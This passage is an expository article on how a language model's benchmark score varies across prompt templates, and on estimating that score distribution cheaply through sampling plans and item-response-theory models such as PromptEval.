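# Estimating how a language model's score varies over many prompt templates from a small number of evaluations

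## What is a score distribution over prompt templates?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share of those questions that it answers correctly. The model receives each question in a prompt, which is the text given to it as input. The template is the fixed text and layout around the question. It may include an instruction, labels such as "Question:", separators and a required answer format. The same model often gets different scores on the same questions under different templates, so a published score depends partly on the choice of template, which most readers never see. A score distribution shows how a model's scores vary across a large set of templates, called the template pool. To obtain it, an evaluator scores the model under every template in the pool. The evaluator can then report a typical score, a poor one and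 a good one instead of the single number a leaderboard would show.

### One question under three templates

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects and four options per question. One foreign-policy question is "How did the 2008 financial crisis affect America's international reputation?" *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, compares the prompts built from this question by three programs: the original MMLU code, Stanford's evaluation suite HELM, and EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness.

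| Part of the prompt | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about us foreign policy." | Same line, plus an extra space | None |
| Label before the question | None | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Label before the options | None | None | "Choices:" |
| Options | A. to D. | A. to D. | A. to D. |
| Last line | "Answer:" | "Answer:" | "Answer:" |

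LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the Harness. The programs also graded answers differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the templates alone. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, while the Harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts.

Evaluators still have not settled on one template. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* lists the templates that four current libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question science benchmark. The template in OpenAI's simple-evals opens with an instruction, prescribes the wording of the last line and tells the model to think step by step. Groq's openbench uses nearly the same text without the step-by-step request. A third library puts the question first and the instruction after the options.

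In an early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. Accuracy differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats for LLaMA-2-13B, a model from the same year. In one task, which was to sort short passages into four types of stereotype, dropping the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Blind guessing would give about 25%, so the format with colons apparently pushed the model towards particular wrong labels. These are extreme cases. The median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points, and Epoch AI judges that the prompt typically matters little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks.

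### The answer table

Suppose the pool holds $I$ templates and the benchmark $J$ questions. An evaluator who runs every template on every question can write the results in a table with $I$ rows and $J$ columns. The entry $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the model answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$, and 0 otherwise. Each entry is a cell, and filling it costs one model call. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, define the template score as the average of a row:

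$$S_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} Y_{ij}.$$

The score distribution $F$ gives, for any score $x$, the share of templates that score $x$ or less:

$$F(x) = \frac{\text{number of templates with } S_i \le x}{I}.$$

The quantile function $Q$ runs the other way. It takes a share $p$ and returns the lowest score that at least that share of templates do not exceed:

$$Q(p) = \min\{x : F(x) \ge p\}.$$

An invented table of five templates and four questions is small enough to work by hand.

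| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Template score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Template 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Template 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Template 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Template 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

In ascending order, the scores are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.00. One template in five scores 0.25 or less, so $F(0.25) = 0.2$. Likewise, $F(0.50) = 0.4$, $F(0.75) = 0.8$ and $F(1.00) = 1$. The median, $Q(0.5)$, is 0.75, because $F$ is only 0.4 at 0.50 and jumps to 0.8 at 0.75. The mean is lower, at 0.65, because template 4's low score pulls it down. With only five templates, the 5% and 95% quantiles are the worst and best scores, 0.25 and 1.00. In a pool of 100 templates, the 5% quantile would be the fifth-lowest score and the 95% quantile would be the sixth-highest.

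### What each summary is good for

Users of consumer products usually know little about writing prompts, and some will word their questions in ways that work poorly with the model. Maia Polo and colleagues propose the 5% quantile as a measure of the performance these users get. They interpret the median as typical performance and the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve.

Developers who build one application on top of a model, by contrast, use a single template for every input, so the bad templates in the pool don't affect their users. For these developers, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, recommend the maximum score over templates and advise checking the winning template on fresh questions. The check is needed because the top score among a couple of hundred templates is partly due to luck.

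Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the mean for model developers because it measures how well performance holds up under rewording. The mean can be far below the best score. On a rhyme-finding task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 0.74 with its best template but averaged 0.17 over all of them. That model might satisfy an application developer but should not satisfy a company with a general chatbot. For platforms that serve many uses, Mizrahi and colleagues multiply the best score by one minus the gap between the best score and the mean. Falcon's score then becomes $0.74 \times (1 - 0.57)$, or about 0.32.

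A benchmark maintainer has to worry that the choice of template will change how models rank. On one task in BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the model T0pp ranked first out of eleven models under one wording of the instruction and ninth under another. A ranking by mean or median score over a pool of templates depends less on any one wording. The spread, which is the best template score minus the worst, measures how far one model's published score could move through the choice of template alone. It is 0.75 in the invented table.

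Adding templates can widen the spread but never narrow it, so spreads from pools of different sizes are not comparable. Sclar and colleagues calculated that going from 10 to 20 random formats would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. The 5% and 95% quantiles don't systematically move apart in this way, since more templates from the same source mostly make them more precise.

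### Which templates, and which runs?

The function $F$ above describes a particular list of templates. Maia Polo and colleagues take that list as given, so nothing is left to estimate once every cell is full. The mean of the five invented templates, for example, is exactly 0.65.

Another possible target is the distribution over all the templates somebody might have written. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) takes this view and treats both questions and prompt variants as random draws. The five templates are then a sample, so even a full table leaves error. Their scores have a standard deviation of about 0.28, so as an estimate for the wider population, the mean of 0.65 has a standard error of about $0.28/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.13, even with the questions held fixed. The part of this error that comes from real differences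 between templates can be reduced only by adding templates, not by adding questions.

The population target is closer to what most leaderboard readers want, but it is harder to define, because "all the templates that might have been written" is vague without a rule for producing them. Sclar and colleagues wrote such a rule as a grammar that combines field names, separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering styles. Messing adds the restriction that variants must keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode, since otherwise they may measure different things. The finite-pool target avoids the problem of defining a population, but whoever picks the pool must decide which templates to include.

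Either way, one must separate differences between templates from differences between repeated runs of a single prompt. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. If template 4 in the invented table were run again and the model got question 2 right, its score would double to 0.50 with no change to the template. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of this variation. Messing cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine accuracy points at temperature zero. He therefore models run-to-run noise and prompt variants as separate variance components. Repeated calls on the same cell make it possible to tell the two apart.

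Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with one implementation also varied within this range, and the differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the prompt affected the score.

Short benchmarks make the confusion worse. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, distinguish a template's score on a finite set of questions from its underlying success probability, $\theta_i$. If answers under one template are independent and each is correct with probability $\theta_i$, then

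$$\operatorname{Var}(S_i) = \operatorname{Var}(\theta_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta_i(1-\theta_i)]}{J}.$$

The first term is real variation between templates and the second is noise. If a model has a 0.7 probability of answering each of 100 questions correctly under every template, the templates are equally good and the first term is zero, but their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. With 14,000 questions, the standard deviation would be 0.4 points. As Tironi and colleagues point out, the formula does not account for some questions being harder than others. When a model nearly always gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, whatever the template, the noise is smaller than the formula gives. Still, Mizrahi and colleagues scored each template on only 100 examples per task, so part of the spread they observed may well be noise.

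### The cost of the full table

A full table needs $I \times J$ model calls. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so 100 templates need about 1.4 million calls for one model. Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models under 100 templates, about 21 million calls in total, to get true distributions they could check their estimates against. Few evaluators could repeat that for every new model. Even with only 100 examples per task, Mizrahi and colleagues needed about 6.5 million evaluations. They left commercial models out of the main experiment partly because GPT-4 alone would have cost thousands of dollars.

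The practical problem is to estimate $F$ and $Q$ from a small part of the table. Maia Polo and colleagues assume that the evaluator can evaluate less than 5% of the cells. For MMLU with 100 templates, 5% is 70,000 calls, as many as running five templates on every question. In their experiments, they use a separate table for each MMLU subject and evaluate as few as 200 cells, or two questions per template. Plain row averages are nearly useless at that level, since a template with two observed answers can only score 0, 0.5 or 1.

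Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, offers a way to do better. Test designers face a similar table, with students as rows and test items as columns, and they explain each answer by the ability of the student and the difficulty of the item. The simplest such model is the Rasch model. Maia Polo and colleagues put templates in the place of students, so that "ability" means how well the one language model performs under a given template. With ability $\theta_i$ (from here on a position on an open-ended scale and no longer a probability) and question difficulty $\beta_j$, the model is

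$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

When a template's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. One unit more ability raises it to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. Answers to a question under any template help to estimate its difficulty, so a template tested on two hard questions is not penalized as if they had been easy. The fitted values also give a probability for each cell that was not evaluated. However, the evaluator has to assume that questions keep the same order of difficulty under all templates. The invented table breaks this assumption, because template 1 succeeds on question 3 and fails on question 4, while template 5 does the reverse. The Rasch model uses only row and column totals, and it assigns all four cells the same probability.

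## Which template and question pairs should be run?

An evaluator who can run only a few percent of the table has to choose which cells to run before fitting a model to them. Some choices give an accurate mean over templates but almost no information about the spread, while others make it easy to compare templates but leave the overall level of accuracy uncertain.

In an invented example, the pool has 100 templates and the benchmark has 200 questions, so the full table has 20,000 cells. The true template scores average 70%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Any two templates disagree on about 10% of the questions, meaning the model is right under one and wrong under the other. The evaluator can make 800 calls, enough to cover 4% of the table. The last column below concerns each template's plain average, the share of correct answers among its observed cells.

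| Sampling plan | Calls | Typical error in the mean over templates | Standard deviation of the plain averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 20,000 | None | 3 points (the true value) |
| The same 8 questions for every template | 800 | 14 points | 8 points |
| Cells drawn at random | 800 | 1.6 points | 18 points |
| One random template per question | 200 | 1.6 points | 35 points |
| Two-way balanced sampling | 800 | 0.8 points | 16 points |

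Running every template on every question gives the mean, the quantiles and every difference between templates. Three of the four plans that run fewer pairs estimate the mean well, but under all four, the templates' plain averages vary far more than their true scores.

### Sharing questions among templates

When every template runs on the same eight questions, no template has an easier set than another. Only questions on which two templates disagree can add error to the estimated difference between them. If they disagree on 10% of questions, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.10/8}$, or about 11 points. If each template had its own eight questions, one might get easier questions by luck, and the standard error would be $\sqrt{2 \times 0.21/8}$, or about 23 points, where $0.21 = 0.7 \times 0.3$ is the variance of an answer that is correct 70% of the time. An evaluator would then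 need about four times as many questions per template to compare two templates as precisely.

The drawback is that all the scores shift together, so if the eight questions happen to be easy, all 100 templates look good. In the example, 0.05 of the 0.21 variance (half the disagreement rate) comes from templates giving different results on the same question, and the remaining 0.16 comes from some questions being harder than others. The mean over templates therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.16/8}$, or 14 points, and adding more templates does not reduce it. Shared questions work well for finding out which of two templates is better, but they are a poor basis for a 5% quantile that readers will take as a level of accuracy.

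Mizrahi and colleagues ran about 240 paraphrased instructions per task on LMentry, a collection of simple language exercises, and about 175 per task on BIG-bench Hard. They used random subsets of 100 questions. Maia Polo and colleagues later treated these results as complete tables, which suggests that the templates within a task shared their questions. With 100 shared questions from a large benchmark and the disagreement rates assumed above, the standard error of a difference would fall to about 3 points and the common shift to about 4.

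### One random template per question

Another plan is to go through the benchmark once and draw a new template for each question. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, recommend a version of this in which they repeat the pass several times and average the scores. They randomise the prompt's instruction, format, option labels and solved examples separately for each question.

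Their argument rests on the variance of an average. With $Y_k$ as the result on question $k$, scored 1 or 0 as before, the average $\bar{A}$ over $m$ questions has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{A}) = \frac{1}{m^2}\left(\sum_{k}\operatorname{Var}(Y_k) + 2\sum_{k<l}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_k,Y_l)\right).$$

When every question uses the same template, a poor template lowers the scores on many questions at once, so the covariances between question scores tend to be positive. There are $m(m-1)/2$ of these covariances, so their sum can be large even when each is small. Drawing a separate template for each question removes most of this shared error.

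In the running example, template scores vary by about 3 points, so a pass with one randomly chosen template typically misses the mean over templates by that much. Using a new template for each question reduces the typical error to $\sqrt{0.05/200}$, or 1.6 points, with the same 200 calls. Matching that accuracy with a single template per pass would take between three and four passes. Li and colleagues report that their method reaches the same variance as averaging single-setting passes with less than half the evaluations. The advantage depends on some templates being better than others across many questions. If a template's success on one question were unrelated to its success on the rest, both plans would be equally accurate.

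Li and colleagues also measured how much scores can vary between runs when each run keeps a single setting throughout. They ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 eight times on each of three benchmarks, changing only the solved examples in the prompt. The best and worst runs differed by as much as 12 points. They found the gap statistically significant in every case, but comparing only the best and worst of eight runs makes a significant result more likely.

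A single pass of this kind is not enough to estimate the scores of individual templates. Suppose each of 100 templates gets one of 100 questions. The model might score 70% under every template, or it might answer every question correctly under 70 templates and none under the other 30. The pass yields about 70 correct answers in both cases, but the 5% quantile is 70% in the first and 0% in the second.

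A little more data per template does not solve the problem. In the running example, each template gets two questions on average. If both answers are wrong, the template may be bad or the questions may be hard. No other template ran on those questions, so the evaluator would need outside information to tell which, such as question difficulties estimated from other models. Repeating the pass with new random templates lets different templates run on the same questions. The evaluator can then fit a statistical model to the results, provided they recorded which template each question received instead of keeping only the overall score of each pass.

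The lack of overlap also prevents an evaluator from estimating local variance, which requires running at least some questions under two or more templates. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this measure of sensitivity, which compares the results of different templates on one question and then averages over questions, from global variance, which compares template averages over a whole dataset. The two can differ greatly. For example, if half the templates succeed only on odd-numbered questions and the other half only on even-numbered ones, every template scores 50% and the global variance is zero, while the local variance is as large as it can be.

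Two templates per question are enough to estimate local variance over all questions, because local variance is half the rate at which random pairs of templates disagree. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* also reports local variance over only "solvable" questions, which the model gets right under at least one template. This restriction prevents a model from looking robust because it always fails. But it requires running many more template and question pairs, because a question that the model solves under one template in ten would look unsolvable 81% of the time if only two were tried.

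Sampling templates and questions together predates the work on score distributions. HELM originally ran every question with three different sets of solved examples and averaged the results. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) compared this with drawing question and prompt pairs at random. With 3,000 calls, HELM's plan covers 1,000 questions three times each, whereas random pairs can cover up to 3,000 questions once each. Perlitz and colleagues resampled existing HELM results and found that the models' win rates against one another varied less from sample to sample with random pairs. They expected a larger gain with more than three prompts to draw from, and they recommended covering as many values of each factor as possible instead of running every combination of a few. They accepted that an evaluator can then no longer isolate the effect of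 a particular question. This matters little for a leaderboard average but a good deal for quantiles.

### Why plain averages distort the quantiles

Suppose the evaluator spreads the 800 calls evenly, so that each template runs on its own eight random questions. A template with a true score of 70% then has a plain average with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{8}} \approx 0.16,$$

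or 16 points. True differences between templates contribute only 3 points. The variances add, so the 100 plain averages have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{3^2 + 16.2^2}$, or 16.5 points. (The slightly lower figure in the table allows for the benchmark having only 200 questions.)

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% quantile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

| | True value | Estimate from plain averages |
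|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 65% | 43% |
| Median | 70% | 70% |
| 95% quantile | 75% | 97% |

An average of eight answers can only be a multiple of 12.5%. By luck alone, the model would get all eight questions right under about six of the 100 templates, so in practice the estimated 95% quantile would be either 87.5% or 100%, about equally often.

The evaluator would conclude that a careless user gets 43% accuracy and an expert gets nearly perfect answers, when the two are really ten points apart. The same 800 calls still give the mean to within about a point, because errors in the individual templates' averages largely cancel when the evaluator adds them up. The errors don't cancel in a quantile, because sorting the templates puts the overestimated ones at the top and the underestimated ones at the bottom. The high quantiles therefore come out too high and the low ones too low.

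Only about 3% of the variance in the plain averages comes from real differences between templates. A template with a perfect average is 30 points above the mean, but its expected score on fresh questions is about 71%, only about one point above the mean.

Adding more calls reduces the noise slowly. On a benchmark with many thousands of questions, the evaluator would need about 233 questions per template, or 23,300 calls, to reduce the noise to 3 points. Even then, the estimated 95% quantile would be 77% instead of 75%. The distortion is smaller when templates differ a lot. With a true standard deviation of 20 points, the same eight questions per template would give a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is still too high.

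Running every template on the same eight questions reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. The plain averages then have a standard deviation of about 8 points instead of 16, because the templates no longer differ in which questions they drew. But the whole distribution may be 14 points too high or too low. To get both the centre and the width about right with the same number of calls, the evaluator needs to spread the calls over many questions and then use a statistical model to separate template quality from question difficulty and chance.

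### Two-way balanced sampling

The simplest plan is to draw 800 cells at random from the table. Every cell is equally likely to be chosen, so the average over the chosen cells is an unbiased estimate of the mean. But the calls fall unevenly. With an average of eight calls per template, about four of the 100 templates would get three or fewer and about three would get fourteen or more. With a budget of 200 calls, about 13 templates would get none. Maia Polo and colleagues call this plan suboptimal for that reason and instead use two-way balanced sampling, which evens out the number of calls per template and per question.

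The procedure starts with an empty set of cells and adds one cell at a time:

1. Find the templates with the fewest cells so far and pick one of them at random.
2. List the questions not yet paired with that template.
3. From this list, keep the questions with the fewest cells so far under any template, and pick one of them at random.
4. Add the cell, update both counts and return to step 1 until the budget runs out.

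Suppose a table has five templates and four questions, and the budget is ten calls. All counts start at zero, so the procedure can pick any pair, such as template 4 and question 2. The next template must then be 1, 2, 3 or 5, and the next question must be 1, 3 or 4. After four calls, every question has one cell. After five, every template has one cell and one question has two. After ten, every template has exactly two cells, and the questions usually have two or three each. The question counts can be slightly less even because the procedure never repeats a cell, and the least-used question may already have been run with the chosen template.

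In the running example, the 800 calls run each template on eight questions and each question under about four templates. Those templates also share other questions with the rest of the pool. A Rasch model needs this overlap to separate the difficulty of a question from the quality of the templates.

None of the choices depend on the model's answers, so the evaluator can list all the template and question pairs in advance and run them in parallel. The evaluator can also use the same list for several models.

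The amount of overlap depends on the size of the benchmark. Since the procedure always picks the least-used questions, it repeats none until every question has been used once. With 200 calls on 200 questions, each question runs under a single template, so the plan matches one random template per question, except that every template gets exactly two questions. Maia Polo and colleagues tested budgets of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 calls per table. In any MMLU subject with more than 200 questions, their smallest budget leaves some questions unused and gives only one answer for each of the others. A difficulty estimate based on one answer is very weak, so at that budget the evaluator depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions.

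Balanced counts do not make the plain averages usable either. One template may still get eight easy questions and another eight hard ones, and the noise in the worked example is 16 points even with perfectly even counts. Maia Polo and colleagues used the same balanced sampling for their baseline of plain averages, so any advantage of their method over that baseline comes from how it uses the answers, not from a better choice of cells.

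### Benchmarks and datasets that sample templates

The best resource for testing sampling plans is a table that someone else has already filled. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, built a very large one from multiple-choice benchmarks that include MMLU, the science test ARC and the reading test RACE. They varied five features of the prompt:

| Feature | Number of values | Example |
|---|---|---|
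| Option labels | 6 | Roman or ordinary numerals |
| Separator between options | 7 | Semicolon or vertical bar |
| Order of options | 6 | Original order, or correct answer first |
| Instruction wording | 13 | "The following are multiple-choice questions about..." |
| Solved examples | 2 | None or five |

Multiplying these together gives 6,552 versions of every question. Habba and colleagues drew 100 random questions from each of 78 datasets, for a total of 7,800 questions and about 51 million cells per model. They ran five open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which produced more than 250 million answers. This took about 5,000 hours on data-centre graphics processors, which they estimate would cost more than $25,000 at cloud prices.

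DOVE runs every template on the same sample of 100 questions from each dataset. Comparisons between templates are therefore paired, but a dataset's overall score depends on which questions were sampled. The largest differences between templates are far too big to be chance. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the OLMo model's accuracy ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the template. Adding solved examples to the prompt usually narrowed the range, but it still exceeded 20 points in the datasets where Habba and colleagues compared prompts with and without them.

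They also found that a model got some questions right under every template and others wrong under every template. Running such a question under more templates adds nothing to an estimate of how much templates matter. An evaluator can't know in advance which questions these are, but their existence is a reason to prefer running many questions with a few templates each over running a few questions with many templates.

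Because the table is full, Habba and colleagues could simulate an evaluator who sees only part of it and wants to find a good template. They used only the 3,276 templates without solved examples. One strategy was to pick the template with the best observed average. Another was to pick the best option label, separator, order and wording separately, each time averaging over the other features. They also tried a linear regression on the four features and a random choice.

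Choosing each template feature separately worked about as well as the regression and better than choosing the template with the best observed score. That last method became reliable only after tens of millions of samples. The full table for prompts without solved examples has about 25.6 million cells per model, so an evaluator using it would have to fill most of the table.

Noise like that in the worked example explains much of this result. If 32,760 calls were spread evenly over 3,276 templates, each template would have only ten answers, and the highest average would mostly reflect luck. But each instruction wording would have 2,520 answers, and each set of option labels would have 5,460. Choosing each feature separately works as long as the features' effects roughly add up. If a separator helped only with one particular wording, the evaluator could miss the best template. The experiment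 was about choosing a template rather than estimating a distribution, but it shows that an evaluator can learn about templates with few or no answers from others that share their features.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, used DOVE's features and related software to draw random prompt variants for MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. They treat all variants that preserve the meaning as equally likely, so the variants they draw are a sample from a population of templates rather than a complete list. They estimated the mean and variance of the scores of five of the leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To decide how many variants to draw, they first ran one relatively cheap model on 100 variants.

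The models' score ranges often overlapped, so someone could support different rankings by choosing different prompts. The method requires no assumptions about question difficulty, and it works for scores other than right or wrong. But it doesn't use results from one template to estimate scores on others, so the evaluator needs a reasonably precise score on every variant. On a benchmark as small as GPQA-Diamond, some of the variance that Lior and colleagues report may also be chance variation that would appear across repeated runs of a single prompt.

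A benchmark can also fix a short list of templates and run all of them. *SCORE* (2025) uses ten prompts with similar meanings for each of its datasets, which are MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the exam collection AGIEval and the mathematics benchmark MATH. Some of the prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the question can come at the beginning, middle or end. *SCORE* runs all ten prompts on the same questions, which allows paired comparisons and a check on whether the model answers consistently. As in the invented five-template table, though, the 5% and 95% quantiles are just the worst and best scores.

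*SCORE* measures randomness between runs separately, with five runs of one fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Fixing the prompt saves model calls, but an evaluator would have to repeat the runs under several templates to learn whether some give less stable answers than others.

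## How does PromptEval fill in the pairs that were not run?

Once the evaluator has run the chosen cells, more than 95% of the answer table is still empty. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the score distribution in four steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to the observed answers.
2. Put the model's predicted probability of a correct answer in every empty cell.
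3. Average each row to get an estimated score for each template.
4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the quantiles.

Fitting the model is the hardest part, because each template has only a few answers. The examples below use 100 templates and a benchmark subject with 227 questions, which makes 22,700 template-question pairs. With 800 calls and balanced sampling, each template is run on eight questions and each question is run with three or four templates.

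### A logistic regression on single cells

PromptEval starts from the Rasch formula given earlier. The chance of a correct answer to question $j$ under template $i$ is $p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. An extra unit of ability $\theta_i$ raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%. Under this formula, a template that is better on one question is better on all of them.

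PromptEval's statistical model assumes that the answers are independent given these probabilities. If the language model gives the same answer every time, as it may at temperature zero, $p_{ij}$ expresses the evaluator's uncertainty about a pair that nobody has run.

Rewriting the formula in terms of log-odds gives

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - \beta_j.$$

This is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Each evaluated cell supplies one row of data. In the Rasch version, the row for template 4 and question 2 has a 1 in the column for template 4, a −1 in the column for question 2 and zeros elsewhere, and the outcome is 1 or 0. The fitted coefficients are the abilities and difficulties. Maia Polo and colleagues choose the coefficients that maximise the log-likelihood over the set $\mathcal{E}$ of evaluated cells:

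$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}} \left[\,Y_{ij}\log p_{ij} + (1-Y_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij})\,\right].$$

A correct answer adds −0.22 to this sum if the predicted probability was 80%, and −1.61 if it was 20%, so confident mistakes lower the sum sharply. With fewer than 2,000 rows and up to a few thousand columns, the fit takes a few seconds on a laptop.

Setting the derivative with respect to $\theta_i$ to zero shows what the Rasch version does with a template's own answers. If $\mathcal{J}_i$ is the set of questions run under template $i$, then at the maximum

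$$\sum_{j\in\mathcal{J}_i} p_{ij} = \sum_{j\in\mathcal{J}_i} Y_{ij}.$$

The predicted number of correct answers on the questions the template was run on therefore equals the actual number. Suppose templates A and B each get six of eight questions right, but A's questions all have difficulty 0 and B's all have difficulty 1. A's ability is then $\log 3$, or 1.1, and B's is 2.1. On a new question of difficulty 0, the predicted chance of success is 75% for A and 89% for B, because B did equally well on harder questions.

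### Too many parameters for a small budget

The Rasch version needs one ability for each template and one difficulty for each question, 327 numbers in total. Adding the same constant to all of them changes no prediction, so only 326 are free. With 800 answers, there are about two and a half answers per free parameter. Maia Polo and colleagues call this a major limitation of the Rasch model, because when the pool of templates or the benchmark is large and few pairs have been run, poor parameter estimates make the estimated score distribution less accurate.

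If a template gets all eight answers right, the likelihood keeps rising as its ability increases, so the best-fitting ability is infinite and the predicted score is 100% on every question of finite difficulty. In the earlier example, about six templates got all eight right by luck.

The smallest budget is worse, because with 200 calls no question has more than one answer. Each difficulty can then fit its single answer perfectly by going to plus or minus infinity, whatever the template abilities are, so the likelihood alone can't distinguish a good template from a bad one. A penalty on large coefficients solves this, and logistic regression software often adds one by default, but the formula that Maia Polo and colleagues maximise has none. A penalty also pulls the template abilities towards one another, so its strength partly determines the width of the estimated distribution.

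Eight answers per template would be too few even if the difficulty of every question were known exactly. Knowing the difficulties would correct for some templates drawing easier questions than others. In the earlier 800-call example, that would cut the noise in each template's average from 16 points to about 8. The true scores there vary by only 3 points, so the estimated distribution would still be much too wide.

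### Describing templates by their features

To reduce the number of parameters, Maia Polo and colleagues compute each template's ability from measured features of its text, called covariates:

$$\theta_i = \psi^\top x_i = \psi_1 x_{i1} + \psi_2 x_{i2} + \dots + \psi_d x_{id}.$$

The vector $x_i$ holds the $d$ features of template $i$, and all templates share the coefficients $\psi$. Suppose the only features are the presence of a colon, with coefficient 0.5, and the number of line breaks, with coefficient −0.2. A template with a colon and two line breaks then has an ability of $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. Question difficulties can also depend on covariates $z_j$, with $\beta_j = \gamma^\top z_j$. Psychometricians call this the linear logistic test model. The framework also allows neural networks in place of the weighted sums, but Maia Polo and colleagues use the linear form in all their experiments.

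The model is still a logistic regression, but columns for template features replace the 100 columns for individual templates. The Rasch model is the special case in which the features are yes-or-no indicators, one for each template.

With 25 features, 800 answers provide 32 per template coefficient instead of eight per template ability. If the difficulties are known, a rough calculation shows how much this helps. In the running example, where chance contributes a variance of about 0.05 per answer, $d$ coefficients fitted to 800 answers leave a typical error in a template's score of

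$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\,d}{800}}.$$

This is 8 points for 100 separate abilities and 4 points for 25 coefficients. The gain grows with the number of templates, because 1,000 templates would need 1,000 abilities but still only 25 coefficients.

In the Rasch version, the predicted number of correct answers matches the actual number for each template. If the model instead uses a feature for whether a template contains a colon, only the totals across all templates with colons need to match. A template that does badly for a reason the features don't capture therefore gets about the same predicted ability as others with similar features. Noise in the coefficients makes the estimated distribution too wide and missing features make it too narrow, so the two errors can partly cancel even when neither is small.

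Maia Polo and colleagues tried text embeddings as question covariates in preliminary tests but saw no improvement, so their experiments give each question its own difficulty parameter. In the example, the covariate version therefore has 252 parameters, compared with 326 for the Rasch version. Errors in the question parameters distort the quantiles less than errors in the template parameters, because a wrong difficulty moves the predictions for all templates in the same direction. Each additional question also increases the computation by adding a column, while additional templates leave the number of columns unchanged.

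### Three ways to obtain the features

The most general option is a pretrained text embedding, which requires only the text of the templates. A sentence transformer, a neural network trained to give similar texts similar lists of numbers, converts each template into such a list. Principal component analysis then reduces the list to 25 numbers by keeping the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Maia Polo and colleagues found this version dependable on all three of their benchmarks and expect it to be the practical choice in most cases.

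Maia Polo and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to produce embeddings suited to the task. Given a template and a token identifying the question, BERT learned to predict which of several language models would answer correctly. A final layer reduced its output to 25 numbers. For MMLU, they had about 1.1 million pairs of templates and questions, each labelled with the results of roughly half of the 15 language models, which gave around eight million results in total. They used 80% of these for training and the rest for validation, and tested the features only on language models left out of the training. They report some further gains, for instance at extreme quantiles on MMLU with small budgets, but an evaluator needs nearly complete tables of results for several models before starting.

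PromptEval fits new coefficients $\psi$ for every model, so template features learned from some language models can help with another even if the models rank the templates differently. The features have to capture properties of a template that affect performance, but a property that helps one model may hurt another. Maia Polo and colleagues compared how the 15 models ranked the templates within each MMLU subject and found little agreement. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, reached only about 0.25 in the subject where they agreed most.

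The easiest option is to count characters and words in each template's text. For BIG-bench Hard and LMentry, Maia Polo and colleagues wrote a function that computes 15 counts, including the numbers of colons, dashes, quotation marks, question marks, line breaks, spaces and words in capitals. They had generated the MMLU templates by swapping separators, spacing and operators (such as the colon after a label), so they could use those choices directly as features.

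Hand-coded features did poorly on LMentry, probably because its templates are paraphrased instructions. One template is "Can {category} be used to classify all the {words} provided?", with words from the question filling the braces. A clumsy paraphrase with the same punctuation and length would have nearly the same feature values, so the regression could barely distinguish the two.

### From cells to template scores

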